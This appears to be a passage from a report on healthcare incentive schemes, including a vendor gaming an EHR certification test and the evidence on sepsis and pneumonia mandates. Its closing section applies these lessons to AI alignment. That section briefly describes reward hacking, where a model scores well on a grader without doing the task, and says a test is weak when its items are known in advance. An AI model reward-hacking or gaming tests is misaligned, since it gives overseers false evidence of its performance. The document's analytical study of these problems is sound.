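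The main burden on clinicians was the working time the software took. Hospitals were rewarded for entering data and earned the same sum whether it took a doctor one minute or ten. Healthcare Innovation's *What New Research Says About Which Federal Financial Incentives Produce Health System* strongly defends the Act but accepts that the early systems were hard to use and that clinicians had good reason to complain. Adler-Milstein and Jha also named usability as an unsolved problem. These judgements about the software do not measure how many hours doctors lost.

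The exchange of records between hospitals also lagged. A hospital can install a system on its own, but it can exchange records only with hospitals whose software can read them, so paying each hospital for its own system does not solve the problem. *The digital divide among U.S. Hospitals delivering health services*, a 2026 study, finds that the Act sped up basic adoption but did little for advanced functions or exchange. It cites critics who called the scheme a "check the box" programme whose requirements did not fit the way clinicians worked. The payments did not close the gap between richer and poorer hospitals either. *EHR Adoption in US Hospitals Progresses, But Challenges Persist* (Syrop, 2015) reports that small and rural hospitals were still behind when the penalties began, and *The digital divide in adoption and advanced use of electronic health records* traces gaps in advanced use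 up to 2023.

These results make sense given what the payer could check. Buying a system is a single decision by a hospital's managers, and a payer can confirm it from a certificate. Using the system well depends on thousands of small actions by doctors and nurses, such as reading a warning about a drug before dismissing it, and the objectives covered only a few of these. A hospital that has moved its records to a computer is also unlikely to go back to paper, whereas recording fell after QOF payments stopped. Bringing such a purchase forward by a few years is therefore worth more than bringing forward a rise in annual checks.

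Adler-Milstein and Jha suspect that the payments worked because electronic records already seemed inevitable, so the money only made adopting them a higher priority. For-profit hospitals, which had held back because they saw no return, responded strongly, according to Health Data Management's *HITECH proves pivotal to hospital EHR adoption*. A technology that hospitals did not expect to need might require a much larger payment, or a permanent one.

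### How eClinicalWorks passed its certification test

The payer relied on the certificate as evidence that a doctor had bought the right kind of product, so its value depended on the test behind it. To get a certificate, a software company declared that its product met the government's criteria, and an accredited laboratory then checked the product against a standard script that set out every step and that companies could read in advance.

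The Justice Department's complaint describes how eClinicalWorks, one of the largest sellers of records software to doctors, used the test script to get its product certified. One criterion required the software to send prescriptions with codes from RxNorm, a standard vocabulary that gives each drug, formulation and dose its own code. The company's staff found in the script the 16 drugs the laboratory would test and typed only their codes into the software, instead of connecting it to the full vocabulary. The product passed and received its certificate in July 2013. In May 2015 the certification body retested the function with the same 16 drugs, and the software passed again.

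The laboratory could easily have improved the test by drawing 16 drugs at random on the day. Software that handled 90% of all drugs correctly would have got all 16 right less than a fifth of the time, and software programmed with only 16 codes would almost certainly have failed. Any test, including a test of an AI model, has the same weakness as the original if developers know the questions in advance.

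The company used other drug codes in place of the missing ones, and some prescriptions went out with a code that did not match the written description. In 2016 it warned customers that the mismatch could lead a pharmacy to dispense the wrong drug or strength. According to the complaint, the software also failed in some situations to check for dangerous drug interactions, and at times displayed several patients' information at once.

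The company's software also could not export summaries for all patients in one action, as the criteria required. A practice would need this if it wanted to change supplier. An employee wrote that he did not think the company wanted "to make it easy to extract tons of patient data". The certification body did catch this failure, in spring 2015.

The doctors who used the software claimed the payments, and they had no way to know that its certificate was unsound. By November 2016, 39,480 of them had declared meaningful use. Under the QOF, a practice that gamed an indicator earned the money itself, whereas here the software company gamed the test to keep its customers eligible, since few doctors would buy a product that cost them their bonus. According to the complaint, the company also paid users up to $500 for each new customer they referred.

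The case came to light through a whistleblower, Brendan Delaney, a software technician who had worked for New York City. He sued in May 2015 under the False Claims Act, which lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of what it recovers. In May 2017 the company and some of its staff agreed to pay $155 million, according to the Justice Department's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million*. Delaney received about $30 million. Three founders were jointly liable with the company for nearly the whole sum, and the developer in charge of the drug codes paid $50,000. For five years the company also had to give customers free updates, let them move their data to another supplier without penalty, and pay an outside body to review its software quality. It did not admit liability, and no court ruled on the allegations.

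Greenway Health paid $57.25 million to settle similar claims, according to Legal Newsline's *Florida electronic health records software developer to pay $57.25 million*. The law firm Foley & Lardner reports that Greenway was also accused of building its test version around the published scripts. The Justice Department's *United States' Complaint in Intervention* against a third company, NextGen Healthcare, alleges false statements that led to improper incentive payments.

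For some requirements, the next edition of the criteria replaced the laboratory test with the company's own declaration that its software complied. Three computer specialists who served medical practices in Georgia sued eClinicalWorks in 2018, alleging that it had also obtained this later certification by fraud. One estimate in the case put the improper payments at up to $388 million. The company denied the allegations, and the case settled mid-trial on confidential terms at the end of July 2026, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Law firms fined $2M over widespread, long-running cover-up in Georgia case* (2026). By then the two sides had spent years fighting over documents, and the court's *Order* of 2026 was the fourth to sanction the company for withholding evidence.

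## Requiring a practice by rule: antibiotic deadlines and sepsis protocols

A hospital could decline the federal payments for electronic records if it was willing to accept the later penalties. A mandate from a government or an accrediting body removes that choice by requiring every hospital to follow a practice at its own expense. A mandate costs the public much less than a bonus and reaches hospitals that would never volunteer for a scheme like Premier's, but any mistake in the rule also affects every hospital.

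### Antibiotics for pneumonia within four hours

In the early 2000s Medicare and the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, set a standard that patients with community-acquired pneumonia, a lung infection caught outside hospital, should get their first antibiotics within four hours of arrival. Hospitals had several reasons to meet the standard, though it was not a law. Many other payers copied it, according to Today's Hospitalist (2008), and Premier's bonuses also covered antibiotic timing. In 2004 a national alliance began publishing hospitals' scores on this and nine other measures, and more than 98% of acute hospitals supplied data (Friedberg, Mehrotra and Linder, 2009, *Reporting hospitals' antibiotic timing in pneumonia*).

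The evidence for early antibiotics came from observational studies, mostly of older patients. *Pay for performance for antibiotic timing in pneumonia* (2006) reports that patients treated earlier did better, even after adjustment for how ill they were. But *Emergency Department Pneumonia Patients Who do not Meet the Six-Hour Criteria* cites studies linking delay to unusual symptoms and crowded emergency departments, either of which could harm a patient even if the delay did not. In a review for emergency physicians, Pines (2009) called the evidence inconsistent. A nationwide 2011 study listed in *When quality measures go bad* (nst, 2011) found no link between hospitals' scores on the timing measure and deaths among their inpatients.

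The patients in the studies were also already known to have pneumonia, whereas an emergency doctor has to decide who has it. Suppose ten breathless patients have been waiting for three and a half hours, and three of them will turn out to have pneumonia. If the doctor gives all ten antibiotics, the hospital scores three out of three. If she waits for clearer signs, the hospital may score zero. The score covers only patients with pneumonia, so giving the other seven drugs they did not need does not lower it.

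*Public Reporting of Antibiotic Timing in Patients with Pneumonia* (Wachter et al., 2008) argues that the rule put doctors under this pressure. Writing for the Society of Hospital Medicine, Robert Wachter called it the "first truly dangerous measure in the era of public quality reporting". He said thousands of patients had received antibiotics for what proved to be heart failure, a clot in the lung or another illness that antibiotics do not treat. Needless antibiotics can cause side effects, encourage resistant bacteria and lead to *Clostridium difficile*, a serious bowel infection. In 2006 another study's lead author, quoted by HCPLive, had already warned of growing pressure on hospitals to score as high as possible.

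The best-known figure comes from one hospital, where doctors were 39% more likely to misdiagnose pneumonia under the four-hour standard (O'Reilly, 2008). The national evidence is weaker. Friedberg and colleagues examined 13,042 emergency visits by adults with respiratory symptoms between 2001 and 2005. Doctors diagnosed pneumonia in 10% of visits before public reporting and 11% afterwards. The difference was not statistically significant, but a one-point rise would mean a tenth more diagnoses, so the study does not rule out a modest effect. The rule probably distorted diagnosis in some hospitals, but nobody has shown that it did so on a large scale across the country.

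Medicare and the Joint Commission responded to the criticism by extending the limit to six hours. Wachter's group thought six hours had no better evidence behind it but would do less harm. They blamed the failure on how the measure was developed. Nobody had tested it in practice or consulted the emergency doctors who would have to follow it, and many of the people who proposed and endorsed it had carried out the original studies. They also suggested treating any score from, say, 80% to 100% as good enough, so that doctors could wait when they were unsure. The QOF's upper thresholds already worked this way.

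Researchers have since designed pneumonia measures that count antibiotic overuse. *Electronic Clinical Quality Measures of Antibiotic Use in Hospitalized Adults* tested one and found that 40% to 55% of patients with uncomplicated pneumonia, depending on the hospital group, took antibiotics for longer than their records justified.

### New York's sepsis regulations

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the organs begin to fail. In April 2012 Rory Staunton, a healthy 12-year-old from New York, died of it a few days after cutting his arm in gym class. *Reducing the burden of preventable deaths from sepsis in Canada* recounts how his paediatrician and an emergency department missed the signs, and how his parents, who had political connections, campaigned to change the rules.

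In May 2013, New York State issued "Rory's Regulations", which required every acute hospital to adopt protocols for recognising and treating sepsis, train staff to use them, and report adherence and patients' outcomes to the state. According to *Time to treatment and mortality for clinical sepsis subtypes*, staff had three hours to measure lactate (a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen), take blood cultures and give broad-spectrum antibiotics. Within six hours they had to consider further steps, including a large dose of intravenous fluid for patients with low blood pressure or high lactate. The state also publicly names hospitals with unusually high or low death rates, according to *In-Hospital vs 30-Day Sepsis Mortality at US Safety-Net and Non–Safety-Net Hospitals*.

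*Decoding Sepsis* cites the programme's own figures, in which risk-adjusted mortality fell from 28.8% to 24.4% over 27 months. But sepsis mortality was falling elsewhere too, so these figures cannot show what effect the regulations had.

In *Association Between State-Mandated Protocolized Sepsis Care and In-hospital Mortality*, Kahn, Davis and colleagues (2019) therefore compared New York with Florida, Maryland, Massachusetts and New Jersey, which had no such rules at the time. They used hospital discharge records for just over a million sepsis admissions to 509 hospitals between January 2011 and September 2015, and published their analysis plan before they received the final data. The table gives the unadjusted share of patients who died in hospital within 30 days.

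| | Before April 2013 | From April 2013 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 26.3% | 22.0% | −4.3 points |
| Four comparison states | 22.0% | 19.1% | −2.9 points |

On these figures, New York improved by 1.4 points more than the other states. The main estimate is larger because mortality in New York had been falling more slowly than in the other states before 2013. Kahn and colleagues used an interrupted time series with a comparison group, which measures how much further New York departed from its earlier trend than the other states did from theirs. By the tenth quarter, mortality in New York was 3.2 points lower than expected (confidence interval 1.0 to 5.4). New York averaged about 18,700 sepsis admissions a quarter, so this amounts to about 600 fewer deaths in three months.

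This effect is large and may be overestimated. The estimate was already 2.0 points in the first quarter, but the state issued the rules in the middle of that quarter, so few hospitals can have had new protocols working by then. Starting the analysis two quarters earlier, in case hospitals had acted on the announcement, gave similar results. When Kahn and colleagues kept only the comparison states whose earlier trends resembled New York's, the estimates were slightly smaller and no longer statistically significant, partly because fewer patients remained. New York also started with the highest mortality, so it had the most room to improve. Kahn and colleagues accept that states with better sepsis care might gain less from similar rules.

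The treatments on the list can explain only part of the gain. According to *Decoding Sepsis*, the share of New York patients who received the full three-hour set rose from 53.4% to 64.7%. The Hospitalist's *Sepsis is a public health crisis* reports that patients who received it between 3 and 12 hours were 14% more likely to die than those who received it within 3. At New York's death rates, that is a difference of about 3 percentage points, so treating another 11% of patients on time would lower overall mortality by only about 0.3 points. The treatments could have contributed more than this, because the adherence figures miss any improvement before hospitals began reporting in 2014. Kahn and colleagues suggest that staff training and closer attention to very ill patients also helped. The evaluation of Advancing Quality suggested something similar about hospitals in north-west England.

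### Side effects and doubts about coding

Kahn and colleagues also checked for harm. Admissions to intensive care did not change significantly. Hospital stays were 0.87 days longer than expected in the first quarter, but most later differences were small and none was significant. *C. difficile* infections, which the researchers had expected to rise with antibiotic use, fell by 1.8 points more than in the other states. The analysis included only patients with sepsis, so it would have missed harm to patients who received antibiotics because a doctor wrongly suspected sepsis. The experience with the four-hour rule gives most reason to worry about those patients.

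The clearest warning sign was New York's use of central venous catheters, tubes inserted into a large vein. By the tenth quarter, it was 4.8 percentage points higher than expected. Use had fallen from 48.0% to 43.2% of patients in the other states, but only from 37.3% to 35.6% in New York. A large trial published in 2014 had found no benefit from the intensive monitoring that often required these catheters. Kahn and colleagues think doctors in other states responded to the trial, while New York's regulations encouraged catheter use. If so, a rule meant to spread good evidence slowed doctors' response to newer evidence.

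If hospitals begin to code milder infections as sepsis on their bills, the death rate among sepsis patients falls even if no more patients survive. Kahn and colleagues tested whether the regulations changed the share of all admissions coded as sepsis and found no significant effect. In the raw data, sepsis admissions per quarter rose by similar amounts, about 21% in New York and 24% in the other states.

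Hospitals may also have recorded patients' other illnesses more fully, as they did when Medicare's billing form changed. The share of sepsis patients with four or more recorded chronic conditions rose from 58.7% to 67.0% in New York and from 68.3% to 69.0% in the other states. Fuller records could exaggerate the adjusted improvement but cannot explain the unadjusted difference of 1.4 points, which is probably the safer figure.

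### The federal sepsis measure

Medicare introduced its own sepsis measure, SEP-1, in late 2015. It covers much the same treatments as New York's protocols, but a case counts as compliant only if staff complete every required item. In the first public results, from 2017, 87% of hospitals reported and their average score was 49% (cited in Kempker, Kramer and colleagues, 2019, *State-level hospital compliance*).

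The review article *Sepsis* cites findings that SEP-1 can involve up to 141 tasks and three hours of documentation for a single patient. It also cites a systematic review that found no high- or moderate-level evidence that SEP-1 improves survival.

*Association Between Implementation of the Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Early Management* covers 117,510 patients with suspected sepsis treated at 114 hospitals in the two years before and the two years after SEP-1 began. As with the QOF, the biggest change was in a simple test that was easy to add. Lactate testing jumped immediately, while the use of broad-spectrum antibiotics kept rising at its earlier rate. The share of patients who died in hospital or left for hospice care did not improve.

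Hospitals' SEP-1 scores may be a poor measure of how well they treat sepsis. A 2025 study, reported by Becker's, found no link between compliance and mortality after adjusting for the complexity of patients' conditions. Patients whose care fell short of the measure tended to be older, have more illnesses and have no fever. Such patients are harder to diagnose and more likely to die, however good the hospital is.

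Medicare has nevertheless attached more money to SEP-1. At first it paid hospitals only for reporting their results. Hospitals that fail to report quality data still lose a quarter of the yearly increase in their rates, according to CMS (2026). SEP-1 now also counts towards Hospital Value-Based Purchasing. HFMA's *Fiscal Year 2027 Medicare Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026) lists it in the programme for every year from fiscal 2027 to 2032. It is one of six safety measures that together make up a quarter of the score, so if the six count equally, SEP-1 is worth about 4 points out of 100. With the current 2% cut and the 2015 rate for converting points into payments, a hospital with $40 million of Medicare payments would earn about $86,000 by going from no points to full points on SEP-1.

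From fiscal 2030, Medicare will also penalise hospitals for high readmission rates after sepsis. Some hospitals and other commenters asked CMS to wait until the country had an agreed definition of sepsis. CMS replied that complete uniformity was unnecessary, but it postponed the penalty by a year and will send hospitals two years of confidential results before the penalty begins.

### Why speed was easier to require for sepsis

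The research on timing was not much stronger for sepsis than for pneumonia. Both sets of studies mostly compared patients treated early with patients treated late, and patients with unclear symptoms tend to be treated late. But sepsis killed about a quarter of the patients in New York's records, so even a small relative gain from faster treatment would save many people. The link between delay and death was also stronger in patients on drugs to raise dangerously low blood pressure, who are among the easiest to recognise as very ill.

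Doctors' certainty matters because the drug helps only patients who have the disease but can cause side effects in anyone who takes it. Pneumonia is hard to identify when patients first arrive. *Delayed diagnosis of pneumonia in the emergency department* cites studies in which 16% to 35% of patients admitted with that diagnosis had something else. Even without a four-hour rule, 12.0% of 17,290 adults treated for pneumonia in Michigan hospitals did not have good evidence of it, according to *Inappropriate Diagnosis of Pneumonia Among Hospitalized Adults*.

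The pneumonia measure counted time from the patient's arrival, including the time the doctor took to make a diagnosis. New York hospitals recorded time from the start of the sepsis protocol, after someone had already suspected sepsis. This puts less pressure on doctors to treat patients they are unsure about, although staff could in principle improve their recorded times by starting the protocol late.

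Measuring the deadline from diagnosis instead of arrival does not completely solve the problem. England first paid hospitals for giving sepsis patients antibiotics within an hour of arrival, then within an hour of diagnosis. *Sepsis* reports that the revised target still led to a marked increase in antibiotic use in emergency departments, including drugs that the same payment scheme was meant to restrict.

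New York also left more to clinical judgement than SEP-1 does. Each hospital wrote its own protocol within the state's requirements, and the state publicly judged hospitals on deaths as well as adherence. A doctor who gave less fluid to a patient with a weak heart might lower the hospital's adherence score but improve its mortality figure. Under SEP-1, staff must justify departures from the protocol in detailed written notes.

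None of these cases has fully satisfactory independent data. Hospitals themselves supplied the pneumonia scores, which could not detect overtreatment. Kahn and colleagues could count deaths, which are hard to fake, but relied on hospitals' codes to decide who had sepsis. They also had no data on deaths after discharge, although the share of patients that New York hospitals sent to nursing homes and similar facilities did not rise. The SEP-1 study identified patients from clinical evidence rather than billing codes, which protects it from changes in labelling, but it had no comparison group because the measure applied nationwide. The study with the stricter definition of patients had the disappointing result, which is one more reason to treat New York's 3.2 points as an upper estimate.

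## Why some schemes did more than others: trials, reviews and a comparison

Most of the evidence so far comes from comparing hospitals or practices that differed in more than their pay. In a randomised trial, researchers choose at random who can earn the money, so the other differences should mostly even out. Researchers have run relatively few such trials on doctors, and most were short, but they are the best place to start for explaining why some payments worked better than others.

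### Trials in American clinics

*Effects of Individual Physician-Level and Practice-Level Financial Incentives on Hypertension Care* (Petersen, Simpson and colleagues, 2013) reports a trial with 83 doctors at 12 clinics for American military veterans. Three clinics paid bonuses to individual doctors, three paid them to the whole practice team, three did both, and three paid no bonuses. Doctors in all four groups could see reports on their own performance, so the trial tested the effect of adding bonuses to feedback.

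Every four months, reviewers who did not know each clinic's group read the records of 40 randomly chosen patients per doctor. The payment was $9.10 for each patient whose blood pressure was under control or who had received an appropriate response, such as a change of drug, plus another $9.10 for each patient on the drugs that guidelines recommended. The table shows the results for blood pressure.

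| Who got the money | Before | Last period | Adjusted gain over control, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual doctors | 75% | 84% | 8.4 (2.4 to 13.0) |
| The team | 80% | 85% | 3.2 (−1.5 to 8.9) |
| Both | 79% | 88% | 5.1 (0.0 to 10.6) |
| Nobody (control) | 86% | 86% | |

Only individual payment had a statistically significant effect, and it cost just $2,672 per doctor, about 1.6% of salary. But the trial does not show that paying individuals works better than paying teams. The confidence intervals overlap, and doctors who could earn both payments received the most money but did no better than those who could earn only the individual payment. The teams were also weak. At two clinics, participants did not know who else was in their practice.

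The control clinics started at 86%, which left them less room to improve, and the individually paid doctors finished at 84%, still below them. With only three clinics in each group, some of the 8.4 points could come from unusually low starting scores that would have risen without the payments. Use of the recommended drugs rose in every group, with no significant difference from the control clinics.

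The payments and reports then stopped. A year later, performance on blood pressure had fallen significantly in all three paid groups compared with the control group, though not to its starting level. The size of the fall is uncertain. The typical individually paid doctor's performance fell by 2.5 points, but the adjusted estimate is 9.3, and only 55 of the doctors were still in the study. Because the reports and payments ended together, the loss of either could have caused the fall.

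Small practices also responded to incentives. *Effect of Pay-for-Performance Incentives on Quality of Care in Small Practices* reports a one-year trial in 84 New York City clinics, starting in April 2009. The city gave all of them the same electronic records software and specialists to help them improve care. Half could also earn up to $200 per patient and $100,000 per clinic, with higher rates for patients who had other illnesses, were on Medicaid or had no insurance.

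Blood pressure control among patients with diabetes rose by 9.0 percentage points in the paid clinics and 1.2 in the others. Appropriate prescribing of drugs against blood clots rose by 12.0 and 6.1 points, and help with stopping smoking by 12.4 and 7.7. The trial found no similar gain for cholesterol. It lasted only a year, and the QOF's gains had also looked good after one year.

### Performance pay against money without conditions

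In a poor country, a bonus can greatly increase a clinic's budget, and the extra money may improve care whether or not it depends on results. In Rwanda, Basinga, Gertler and colleagues (2011), in *Effect on maternal and child health services in Rwanda*, dealt with this by giving 86 control clinics the average amount that 80 paid clinics earned, with no conditions. The paid clinics received a set price for each of 14 services, multiplied by a quality score between 0 and 1. Some of the effects after about two years were:

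| Service | Price | Before | Effect, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth in a clinic | $4.59 | 35% | +8.1 |
| Preventive visit in the past four weeks, child under two | $0.18 | 21% | +11.9 |
| Preventive visit in the past four weeks, child aged two to four | $0.18 | 8% | +11.1 |
| Four or more prenatal visits | $0.37 | 18% | +0.8 (not significant) |
| Full vaccination | $0.92 | 68% | −5.5 (not significant) |

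Basinga and colleagues conclude that payment worked best for services that paid well and took little effort. Child visits rose although each paid only 18 cents, which may be because a clinic earned another $1.83 if it referred a malnourished child to hospital. Nearly half of Rwandan children had stunted growth, so the average visit could be worth about $1.10. This explanation is plausible, though it came after the results. Vaccination paid almost as much but did not rise, perhaps because it takes many visits and a national campaign was already raising it everywhere.

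The trial's data are better than most. Auditors made unannounced checks every quarter, interviews with about 1,000 patients found under 5% false reporting, and the researchers measured the effects with their own surveys. The random allocation was imperfect, because the government redrew district boundaries and the researchers had to switch eight districts between the groups. The groups were similar on most measures at the start.

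Later trials found smaller or less consistent advantages from performance pay. *Impacts of performance-based financing on health system performance* (Shapira, Clarke-Deelder and colleagues, 2023) compared 30 health zones in the Democratic Republic of Congo that had performance pay with 28 that got equal unconditional grants. After about five years, coverage of priority services was 3 points higher with performance pay, and the quality of treatment in observed consultations was 5 points higher. Health centres without performance pay averaged 55% on that quality measure, so most of the shortfall remained even with the gain. The zones with performance pay also had auditing, a quality checklist and new management tools, which may account for some of the gain.

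*Decentralized facility financing versus performance-based payments in primary health care* (Khanna, Loevinsohn and colleagues, 2021) compared performance pay in Nigeria with plain grants half as large. Clinics in both groups controlled their own money and received the same supervision and training. Performance pay raised the share of births in clinics by 10 points more than the grants did. It did no better on anything else, despite giving clinics twice as much money. Vaccination and the use of mosquito nets were about 6 points lower than under the grants, though these two differences were only weakly significant.

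Performance pay did better against plain grants in the clinics' own monthly records than in the household surveys Khanna's group used. *Effect of performance-based financing on health service delivery* (Sato and Belel, 2020) used the clinic records for one of the three Nigerian states and found that performance pay raised most of the services it counted, including prenatal visits, more than plain grants did. Clinics paid for each recorded service have a reason to record all of them, which could explain part of the disagreement, although outside auditors checked the figures from clinics on performance pay every month.

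*Cost–effectiveness of results-based financing, Zambia* (Zeng, Shepard and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial with three groups of districts, which received performance pay, plain funding or no extra money. Relative to the districts with no extra money, births in clinics rose by 12.8 points under performance pay and 17.5 under plain funding. Performance pay was significantly better than plain funding on only two services, injectable contraceptives and one childhood vaccine. The vaccine result is puzzling, because coverage of the diphtheria vaccine, which many countries give in the same injection, did not differ.

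The two programmes were supposed to have similar funding, but performance pay cost $7.91 per person over 27 months and plain funding cost $2.16. Zeng and colleagues estimate that, compared with no extra money, performance pay cost $809 per QALY and plain funding $413. By their figures, moving from plain funding to performance pay costs about $1,300 per additional QALY, which is below their $2,639 threshold for good value in Zambia. But they calculated these QALYs with a model that estimates lives saved from coverage, and most of performance pay's advantage comes from the two services.

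The World Bank's *Improving Effective Coverage in Health*, using evidence from nearly 40 countries, finds that projects with performance pay produced gains, but not necessarily because of the incentives. In its account of the report, the World Bank (2022) suggested that countries might drop performance pay and keep the other parts of these projects, such as letting clinics control their own budgets.

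### What the reviews found

Cochrane's review of primary care found insufficient evidence to support or reject financial incentives. Its search ended in August 2009, and three of its seven studies were trials about smoking, so it offers little evidence about the schemes described here. *Association of Economic Policies With Hypertension Management and Control* is more favourable, since all seven of its studies of quality incentives linked them to better treatment and control of blood pressure. Blood pressure may suit this kind of payment, because a doctor can often respond to a high reading during the same visit.

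Zaresani and Scott (2021), in *Is the evidence on the effectiveness of pay for performance schemes*, calculated the share of results that were statistically significant in each of 116 studies published between 2010 and early 2018. The share was about 20 percentage points lower in randomised trials and difference-in-differences studies than in weaker designs, such as before-and-after comparisons. Some of the apparent success of pay-for-performance is therefore probably a product of poor methods. However, the share does not measure how large the effects were, because a trivial effect can be significant in a huge study and a trial with 12 clinics can miss a useful one.

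The share of significant results was 12 percentage points lower for schemes that paid for improvement than for other schemes. This is not encouraging for the QOF's new vaccination rule, although the difference might arise because payers choose this design for providers who already have trouble improving. Larger payments were associated with a higher share of significant results, but the link was weak, and only 42 studies reported enough information to test it.

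### The schemes side by side

The table compares the main schemes and trials. A dash means the studies described here gave no result. The table leaves out the Nigerian and Zambian trials because the performance group also got more money, and Medicare's physician scores because the evidence on them compares doctors within a single year. The figure for Rwanda's share of revenue comes from Zaresani and Scott.

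| Scheme | Size of incentive | Rewarded or required | Starting point | First effect | Lasting effect | Known gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QOF | 20–25% of practice income at first | Mostly processes | Often high, and rising | +6.1 points on the median indicator | +0.7 points at three years | Some extra exclusions |
| Premier | 1–2% of Medicare payments, by rank | Mostly processes | Volunteers already tracking quality | +2.6 to 4.1 on process scores | Mostly gone in five years; no effect on deaths | – |
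| Advancing Quality | 2–4% bonus, by rank | Mostly processes | 21.9% died | 0.9 to 1.3 points fewer deaths | 0.1 points at 42 months | – |
| Hip fracture tariff | 14% of hip fracture payments | Full set of care per patient | 10.9% died in 2007 | Faster surgery | Deaths fell 1.7 points more than in Scotland, partly from audit | – |
| Hospital Value-Based Purchasing | Up to 2% of Medicare payments | Processes, ratings, outcomes, spending | Scores already public | None clear | Fewer pneumonia deaths only | – |
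| Readmission penalties | Up to 3% of Medicare payments | Fewer returns in 30 days | 21.5% returned | Faster fall, up to half from coding | Perhaps a third of the fall was better care | Possibly some use of observation beds |
| Electronic records, hospitals | Millions of dollars each | Buying and using software | 15% had it | +7.9 points a year | 84% had it by 2015 | Alleged cheating on certification tests |
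| Four-hour antibiotic rule | Mostly publicity and accreditation | Speed of treatment | – | – | Relaxed to six hours | Antibiotics for patients without pneumonia |
| New York sepsis rules | None; a legal duty | Protocols and reporting | 26.3% died | 1.4 to 3.2 points fewer deaths | – | No sign in sepsis coding |
| SEP-1 | Payment for reporting at first | Full set of sepsis care | – | More lactate tests | No fall in deaths in two years | – |
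| Veterans' clinics | 1.6% of salary | Blood pressure control or response | 75% | +8.4 points | Fell after payment stopped | – |
| Small New York practices | Up to $200 a patient | Heart disease prevention | – | +5 to 8 points | – | – |
| Rwanda | 22% of revenue | 14 services, adjusted for quality | 35% of births in clinics | +8 points for births | – | Under 5% false reports |
| Congo | $1.60 per person a year | Services and quality | Quality scores near 50% | – | +2 to 5 points in five years | – |

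### Size of payment and starting point

The size of the payment explains little of the difference between schemes. The QOF offered practices a quarter of their income, yet quality of care was barely above its earlier trend after three years. Veterans' doctors responded more strongly at first to payments worth 1.6% of salary. The best evidence that size matters is the variation in prices in Rwanda, which is a single case.

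A better predictor of a scheme's effect is whether treating one more patient well always earns the provider more money. The veterans' clinics, the small New York practices, Rwanda, Congo and the hip fracture tariff all paid for each patient or service. Premier paid by rank, and the QOF stopped paying more once a practice reached the upper threshold. Under Medicare's hospital purchasing, hospitals with nothing to gain from a small improvement tended to improve less. Advancing Quality is the exception, since it was a contest and still had a good first 18 months. The pattern also partly reflects how the schemes were studied, because four of the five that paid per patient or service were trials in which clinics also had close monitoring or practical help. The explanation has decent support, but nobody has randomised clinics between paying for every patient and paying by rank or threshold.

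Pay-for-performance improves processes of care more when they start from a low level. The QOF indicators and the Premier hospitals that started lowest improved most. In Rwanda, 95% of women already had at least one prenatal visit, and payment did not raise that figure. These comparisons exaggerate the effect, because low scores tend to recover anyway. Neither Premier nor Medicare's purchasing programme did more to reduce deaths at hospitals with poor results. A low score may also mean that the task is hard. Only 18% of Rwandan women in the paid group had made four prenatal visits at the start, and that share hardly changed.

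### Tasks that a payer can check

The more lasting gains were mostly in separate, visible events, such as buying software, screening diabetic patients' eyes or operating on a broken hip. Births in clinics are another example, and they are hard to fake when auditors can ask the mother. They rose in Rwanda and were the one clear success of performance pay in Nigeria. In Zambia, funding without performance incentives did at least as well on births, so even events that are easy to count do not always need an incentive.

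Schemes also need to pay for results that doctors can control. Petersen and colleagues paid for a proper response to high blood pressure as well as for controlling it, so a doctor did not lose money over a patient whose pressure stayed high despite treatment. *Financial incentives and physician commitment to guideline recommended hypertension management*, which surveyed the doctors in that trial, suggests that money may not strengthen their commitment when they think their results depend on things beyond their control. In Rwanda, too, payment had a larger effect on what staff did during a visit than on whether patients came for all their prenatal visits.

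A task can be easy to check but still bad to reward. The four-hour antibiotic rule rewarded a single event with a recorded time, but did not lower the score for needless treatment. The evidence for this objection comes mainly from that rule, with some support from England's payments for fast sepsis treatment.

It is harder to tell whether independent measurement made schemes succeed, because none of these schemes changed who did the measuring while keeping the payment the same. Independent measurement does show how much of a reported gain to believe. Even the veterans' trial was not fully independent. Its reviewers had no stake in the result, but they read notes that the paid doctors had written, and for mildly raised blood pressure a note recommending lifestyle changes counted as a proper response.

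### Agreement and practical help

Getting doctors' agreement seems more useful for catching flawed rules than for improving care. Emergency doctors had no say in the four-hour rule and could have pointed out its flaw. Doctors widely supported the QOF's indicators, but the indicators brought little lasting gain. The hip fracture tariff is the only scheme here in which agreement clearly came before a large improvement, and in that case the specialist societies had also set up an audit.

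The evidence for practical help is stronger. Advancing Quality's hospitals hired specialist nurses, and New York's sepsis rules required staff training. In Nigeria, clinics given supervision, training and a modest budget of their own did nearly as well as clinics given twice the money plus incentives. Improvements under a bonus scheme may therefore be partly due to the help that comes with the bonus.

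Money and help may still work better together. In the veterans' trial, 25% of the control group opened an early feedback report on the study's website, compared with 67% of those who could earn money. Petersen and colleagues suggest that payment may work by making people more interested in their own performance. If so, a small payment could be enough to get doctors to read their reports, but they might stop reading when the payments end.

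## What an incentive for alignment methods could be attached to

The medical schemes did best when they paid for separate, visible tasks, so a payer who wanted to spread alignment methods would need to find similar tasks in AI development. The payer would also need evidence that these tasks make models safer, a way for outsiders to check that developers did them, and observable results. Current methods only partly meet these conditions.

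### Alignment methods in current use

Developers first train a language model on a large body of text, then adjust its behaviour in a stage called post-training. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, an automated grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model can learn to score well without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. Reward hacking resembles the gaming of medical indicators.

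Developers commonly align a model by training it further on examples of the behaviour they want. In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a study of how well AI systems can do this work. Claude searched the research literature, proposed a method and training data, trained a small model, tested it and tried again. It worked separately on ten failures that public tests could already measure, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's restrictions).

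Anthropic measured success as the share of the "safety gap" that a method closed. If training raises a model's score on tests of deception from 60 out of 100 to 94, it has closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score. Claude's methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap on the ten failures and an average of 85% on deception. The best methods also worked on tests that Claude had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

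Six human researchers who proposed methods for reducing deception closed 20% of the gap on average. Anthropic does not treat this as a direct comparison with Claude, because the researchers had up to eight hours and no chance to revise, while Claude made more than 150 attempts in one run. The study's paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), also reports that giving Claude human ideas to start from did not improve its results.

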